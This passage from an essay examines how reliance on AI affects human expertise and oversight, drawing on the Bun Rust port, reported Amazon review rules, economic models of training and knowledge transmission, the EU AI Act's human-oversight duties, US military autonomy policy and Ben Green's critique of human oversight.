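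Bun also had thorough automatic tests, with more than a million checks. Because these did not depend on the language Bun was written in, Sumner could run the same tests on the new version. He confirmed that they were running before he accepted it. A person who cannot program can also see whether a test passes, so good tests let non-programmers do some of the checking that would otherwise require an expert. A new program has no such tests until somebody who understands what it should do writes them or checks the ones AI writes.

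Sumner reports 19 known regressions that the tests missed, things that used to work and no longer did, all of which his team fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Rust, the release version skipped the line, so some web pages failed to update properly during development. Knowing both languages makes such an error much easier to diagnose.

Bun's new version now runs inside Anthropic's programming tool. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his copy of the tool and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. The port shows that AI can safely write most of a large program when an expert is in charge, but Sumner gained his expertise before AI could do this work.

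*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described using AI to take on work that had been beyond their reach. They are still programmers and may learn as they go, but at first they will know less about that work than someone who learned to do it without AI.

### Did Amazon require senior approval?

A company can deal with this problem by having experts approve what less experienced people produce with AI. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had decided to do this after a series of outages. Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's stores, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. This account appears in a repost of the article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

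Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. She also relays a newspaper's claim that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

Amazon called reports of a new approval requirement for engineers using AI "false". It repeated this denial to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considered the cause unrelated to AI and blamed its systems for letting one person's mistake spread so far.

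The two accounts may be partly compatible. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews before making a change. If this is right, Amazon did tighten its reviews, but perhaps for all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. The rule about senior approval remains unconfirmed.

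Such a rule would have checking done by people who are able to do it, but it could take up a lot of their time. Suppose a senior engineer spends 10 hours a week reviewing changes from junior engineers. If AI triples the number of changes and each takes as long to review as before, she will spend 30 hours a week on reviews. The company will then need more senior engineers or have to accept less careful reviews.

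### Who pays to train the next experts?

Senior engineers usually build their skills as juniors, by learning from the work and from colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, found in 12 of 13 interviews that they used AI instead of asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked colleagues about their company's rules and the overall design of its software. Most thought they were learning less deeply than they would have by reading and by trial and error.

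Employers have a reason to allow this loss of skill. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains it with an argument by Gary Becker. If a company pays to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, a rival can hire the employee afterward without paying for the training. Companies have avoided this problem by having juniors do useful work while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

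AI may also make a fully trained person more valuable, which gives the firm a reason to keep training people. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare these effects using the ratio of the value a trained graduate produces with AI to the value AI produces alone. They show that apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as before if this ratio is above *e* (about 2.72). If AI alone produces work worth 100 and the graduate with AI produces work worth 300, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If AI alone then improves to 150 and the graduate still produces 300, the ratio falls to 2 and training is at risk.

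On this measure, an AI that makes many mistakes should threaten training less than an excellent one, because its work is worth less without an expert. But a firm that isn't harmed by the mistakes may overvalue that work, and could then stop training people even though its customers still need experts.

### A model of how knowledge passes between generations

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models the economy-wide effects of AI taking over junior work. In the model, people spend 20 years as novices and then 20 as experts. Production requires an expert's knowledge and some routine tasks, which either novices or machines can do.

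Novices who do the routine tasks learn from the randomly chosen experts they work with and also have ideas of their own. When a novice becomes an expert, her skill equals that of the best expert she worked with or the quality of her own idea, whichever is higher. The next generation then learns from her. The economy grows as good methods spread and people discover better ones.

When machines get cheaper, experts use more of them and work with fewer novices. The experts' income rises immediately. But fewer novices work with a very good expert, so the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been and has less to teach.

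Ide finds that a competitive market automates too much junior work. Novices accept low wages in return for learning, but they have no savings to pay an expert more for it. The people who would later have learned from those novices have no say in the decision.

The effect on growth, in percentage points per year, is

$$100(1+g)\left[1-(1-a\,x^{1/\theta})^{\theta/T}\right]$$

Here $g$ is annual growth before the change, $a$ is the share of junior tasks that machines take over, and $x$ is the share of growth that comes from passing on knowledge. $\theta$ measures how much experts differ in skill, and $T$ is the number of years in each career stage. Ide sets $g$ to 2%, $x$ to 65%, $\theta$ to 0.5 and $T$ to 20.

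If AI automates 30% of junior tasks, $a\,x^{1/\theta}$ is 0.30 × 0.65², or about 0.127. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.873. Raising that to the power 0.5/20 gives about 0.9966, so annual growth falls by about 0.35 percentage points. If AI automates only 5% of the tasks, growth falls by about 0.05 points.

These reductions accumulate, even though they look small. In the 30% case, Ide assumes that AI also gives output a one-time boost of 7%. Slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

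Ide presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out any new ideas that AI produces or helps people produce, which is a large omission for a model in which ideas drive growth. They also assume all junior tasks teach something. Automating a task that teaches nothing would save money without harming the next generation. If firms created new junior jobs after 20 years, growth would recover, but the economy would permanently have less expertise than it otherwise would.

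AI can also advise experts on what they failed to learn when they were young. Ide finds that this makes up for some of the loss, but it gives novices less reason to learn. His model measures skill by what people produce, not by how well they catch a machine's errors. But if people learn both from the same experience, a shortage of experts would also be a shortage of people who can check AI.

### Which skills can people afford to lose?

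People have given up skills before without much harm. Satellite navigation has made drivers worse at finding their own way, but a driver who takes a wrong turn usually soon notices and loses only a few minutes. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators, which hardly ever get a sum wrong.

Caosun and Aral model a manager who decides how much of a worker's job to give to AI. In the model, workers keep their skill by practicing and lose it by relying on AI. If AI alone produces more than a fully skilled worker, automating the whole job permanently raises output, even though the worker's skill falls to zero.

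A moderately good AI can have the opposite effect. In a version where AI helps all workers equally, a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit without AI. With one set of parameter values, the manager's best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the job. Output first rises to about 1.11 units. The worker's skill then gradually falls by an eighth, and output settles at about 0.98, slightly lower than before. A manager who foresees this will still adopt the AI if she values early gains enough.

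The Polish results, if AI caused them, look more like this second case. Doctors using AI found adenomas no more often than they had before AI was introduced, so the software had not yet made their skill unnecessary.

The model covers only average output, so an organization also needs to consider what happens when the system fails. It can more safely let a skill lapse if failures are obvious and do little harm, or if another reliable system can take over. If failures are rare but disastrous, it may need to keep a few people in practice even when AI usually does better than they do.

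*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, reports that they now learn new programming languages less often or less thoroughly, while getting better at designing software and directing AI. That may be a good trade if automatic checks can catch the errors they no longer know how to find.

The Bun port is partly an example of such a trade. In Zig, programmers had to track when the program could release each piece of memory, and their mistakes caused crashes. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that would use memory after releasing it. Sumner's team can therefore rely less on this difficult skill, because the compiler applies the same rule to every line it can check. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections where the compiler cannot rule out such errors, so somebody still needs to know how to manage memory by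 hand.

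## Laws that require competent human overseers

The law may require employers to keep some of a skill they would rather let lapse. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages, requires organizations that use certain AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them. This requirement restores part of the labor and training cost that the organizations hoped to save.

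The earlier cost comparison illustrates the effect. Take the adopter that bears a third of a 3,000 loss and so prefers novices with AI. Suppose it could either add a skilled overseer for 70 per case, who catches three-quarters of the AI's errors, or send the novices on a short course for 1 per case, which leaves their catch rate unchanged. These numbers are all invented.

| Option | Cost to the adopter | Cost to everyone |
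|---|---|---|
| Expert | 150 | 250 |
| Novice with AI, catching a quarter of errors | 110 | 290 |
| The same novice after a short course | 111 | 291 |
| Novice with AI and a skilled overseer | 120 | 180 |

The adopter won't hire the overseer voluntarily, because she costs 70 per case and saves the adopter only 60. A law that requires the adopter to hire her costs it 10 per case and saves other people 120. The adopter still uses the AI, and would return to the expert only if the overseer cost more than 100 per case. But if the law accepts the short course as proof of competence, the adopter will pay for the course instead and almost nothing will change.

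### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's main oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act names), overrule the system and stop it safely. For AI that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for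 police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It lets deployers decide how to organize their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

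Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Organizations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every organization and was a particular burden on small ones.

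The change probably matters less for catching errors than it may seem. In the aircraft-recognition experiments, Kahn and colleagues did not find that people who knew more about AI followed wrong advice less often. Article 26 is more relevant because "competence" could include skill at the task itself. The 2026 amendment did not change Articles 14 and 26.

It did postpone them, however, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late:

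| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | In force, with the weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. But if a provider has put a model of a high-risk system on the EU market before the deadline, the high-risk duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption covers units of the same model sold later. An employer could therefore buy an old model in 2029 and apparently avoid Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on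 August 2, 2030.

### An employer that wants novices to run the system

Suppose a large retailer that receives 1,200 job applications a day plans to replace its recruiters with clerks who have two days' training. The clerks would use a new AI system that sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject". Sifting CVs is a high-risk use, even if a clerk approves each result. The European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

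From December 2027 the retailer would have these duties:

| What the retailer must do | What Article 26 leaves open |
|---|---|
| Assign competent overseers | Whether they must know recruitment, know the AI, or catch a certain share of errors |
| Make sure they have the necessary training | Its length and content, and whether it ends with a test |
| Give them authority and support | How many applications one person may oversee in a day |
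| Monitor the system as the provider instructs, and keep its logs for at least six months | How many results to check, if the instructions don't specify a number |
| Suspend the system and report it if its use may present a risk | What error rate would be high enough |
| Tell applicants that it uses the AI | |

Article 26 requires competence only of the people who oversee the system, not of everyone who operates it. The retailer could keep its clerks and retain one experienced recruiter as the overseer. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the weaker AI took about 30 seconds per application. At that speed, 1,200 applications would take ten hours, so one recruiter could not read them all in a normal working day. The retailer could keep two recruiters, or have one read only a sample or only the rejections. These options differ in cost and in the errors they miss, and the Act does not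 specify which to use.

The retailer might go further and name the clerks themselves as overseers. A regulator could object that two days' training is too little, but the Act sets no threshold. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the law, gives the maximum fine for breaching most duties of this kind as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Rejected applicants can also complain to the authorities and ask for an explanation of the decision. A cautious retailer may therefore keep more expertise than the Act strictly requires, though others may bet that nobody will be able to prove their clerks incompetent.

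The Commission's 167-page draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on providers' and deployers' duties will follow, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already covered some of these duties in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it intends to update as the European standards develop.

A draft European standard on human oversight came out in August 2026. The contents list of the German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes sections on testing for automation bias and on training material for overseers. Only one heading mentions the competence of reviewers, and it is in the part on remote biometric identification. The retailer may get a better-designed system from this standard but still not learn how competent its overseer must be.

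The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a related problem with how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from their work setting, which the deployer controls. A warning on the retailer's screen won't help much if the overseer has ten hours of reading to finish in eight. The article also argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, because a court can't easily establish what an overseer was aware of.

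### Military rules

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" that came up in connection with Project Maven. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the directive sets requirements for testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the January 2023 version also makes commanders and operators responsible for using these weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war.

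That makes oversight depend heavily on what operators know. A duty of care would have done little to help the Patriot crew in Kuwait recognize that the software had mislabeled the Tornado.

The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so that the policy keeps pace with the technology, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3. In July the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a hurried revision if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. His concern is understandable,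 given that the Pentagon treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect systems in its AI strategy of January 2026.

The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing procedures into law and forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill does not specify what that judgment involves, so it is unclear whether an officer who approves a target every few seconds would meet the requirement.

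The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what the systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. This addresses the problem with the Patriot crews more directly than Article 14, which calls only for awareness. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it does not specify how long the training should last or what standard trainees must reach.

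### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can make matters worse. He analyzed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which relied on a person to supervise or make the final decision. According to the summary by Sterz and colleagues, he found little evidence that people can do this reliably. They follow wrong output and overrule correct output, and remedies such as training them or showing them the system's confidence level help only inconsistently.

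If the overseer cannot catch the errors, the rule makes a flawed system easier to defend. Suppose the retailer's AI wrongly rejects one good applicant in eight. The public might not accept that from software alone. With a recruiter in place, the retailer can reply that a person reviews every decision, even if she approves nearly all of them. She may also take the blame, as the Patriot tactical director nearly did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

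Before a government agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would therefore require it to justify using one and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

The retailer could run a fairly simple test of this kind by mixing 100 applications that the AI had wrongly rejected into the overseer's normal work and counting how many rejections she overturned. If she overturned 20, the retailer would have to defend a system that leaves 80% of wrongful rejections in place, and could no longer rely on her job title alone. The trial behind the FDA's authorization of IDx-DR followed similar logic.

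Green's proposal has difficulties too. An overseer who knows she is being tested will be more careful than she is six months later, so the retailer would have to repeat the test without warning. Dangerous failures may be so rare that nobody has enough examples to test with. A strict reading of the proposal could also block a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, because nobody can oversee it well. Green's first step allows such a system, as long as the institution justifies using it by its accuracy and doesn't count on an overseer to improve it.

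### Why keep the rules?

The evidence on human oversight is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and others that develop better ways for people and machines to share decisions. In one method, the machine gives a set of possible answers that has a known chance of containing the right one, and a person chooses among them unless the set has only one answer, in which case that answer stands. On some tasks, restricting people to the machine's set made the final decisions more accurate.

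This method still needs a person who can choose well, and members of the public in Bean and colleagues' chatbot study mostly could not. A competence rule helps here because it keeps an employer from giving that choice to whoever is cheapest.

The Act also does not allow human oversight to substitute for a reliable system. Article 14 particularly covers risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including accuracy and robustness. Some of the deployer's duties do not depend on spotting each error as it happens. Someone can find a pattern of mistakes in the logs months later, and the duty to suspend a risky system gives that person a reason to act. Without a law, the hypothetical adopter at the start of this section would have none of these safeguards, because it saves money by doing without the overseer.

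Green's objection is strongest against rules that require only a human presence. Article 26 also requires competence, but as long as competence has no measure, an employer can comply with an overseer who does little more than be present. Regulators could combine Article 26 with Green's test by letting employers show competence through the share of errors their overseers catch.

### How to measure oversight

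Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding goals. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where the person must find wrong output and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so the person must also avoid overriding correct output.

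A test that measures only error detection can make harmful oversight look respectable. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better AI would have scored roughly 50% on such a test, even though they made the results worse overall by overruling correct recommendations. The retailer's test should therefore include correct rejections as well as wrongful ones.

Oversight can also take place at several levels. Besides a person who checks individual results as they appear, Gaube and colleagues propose one level to find problems across many cases and another to enforce legal duties. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding on brain scans, radiologists would correct single reports, while a safety officer would watch for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy. Checking for patterns could suit an adopter with few experts. A recruiter who can't read 1,200 applications a day could still notice from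 a week's totals that the AI has stopped recommending anyone over 50, though she would miss a single unfair rejection that fits no pattern.

Even experts need time and a workable method. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests in their own fields. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clearer idea of their job. These are the participants' impressions, which may not match how many errors they caught.

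All of them had the competence that Article 26 requires, but they lacked time, which comes under "the necessary support". An employer that has adopted AI to save labor will be reluctant to pay for the extra minutes.
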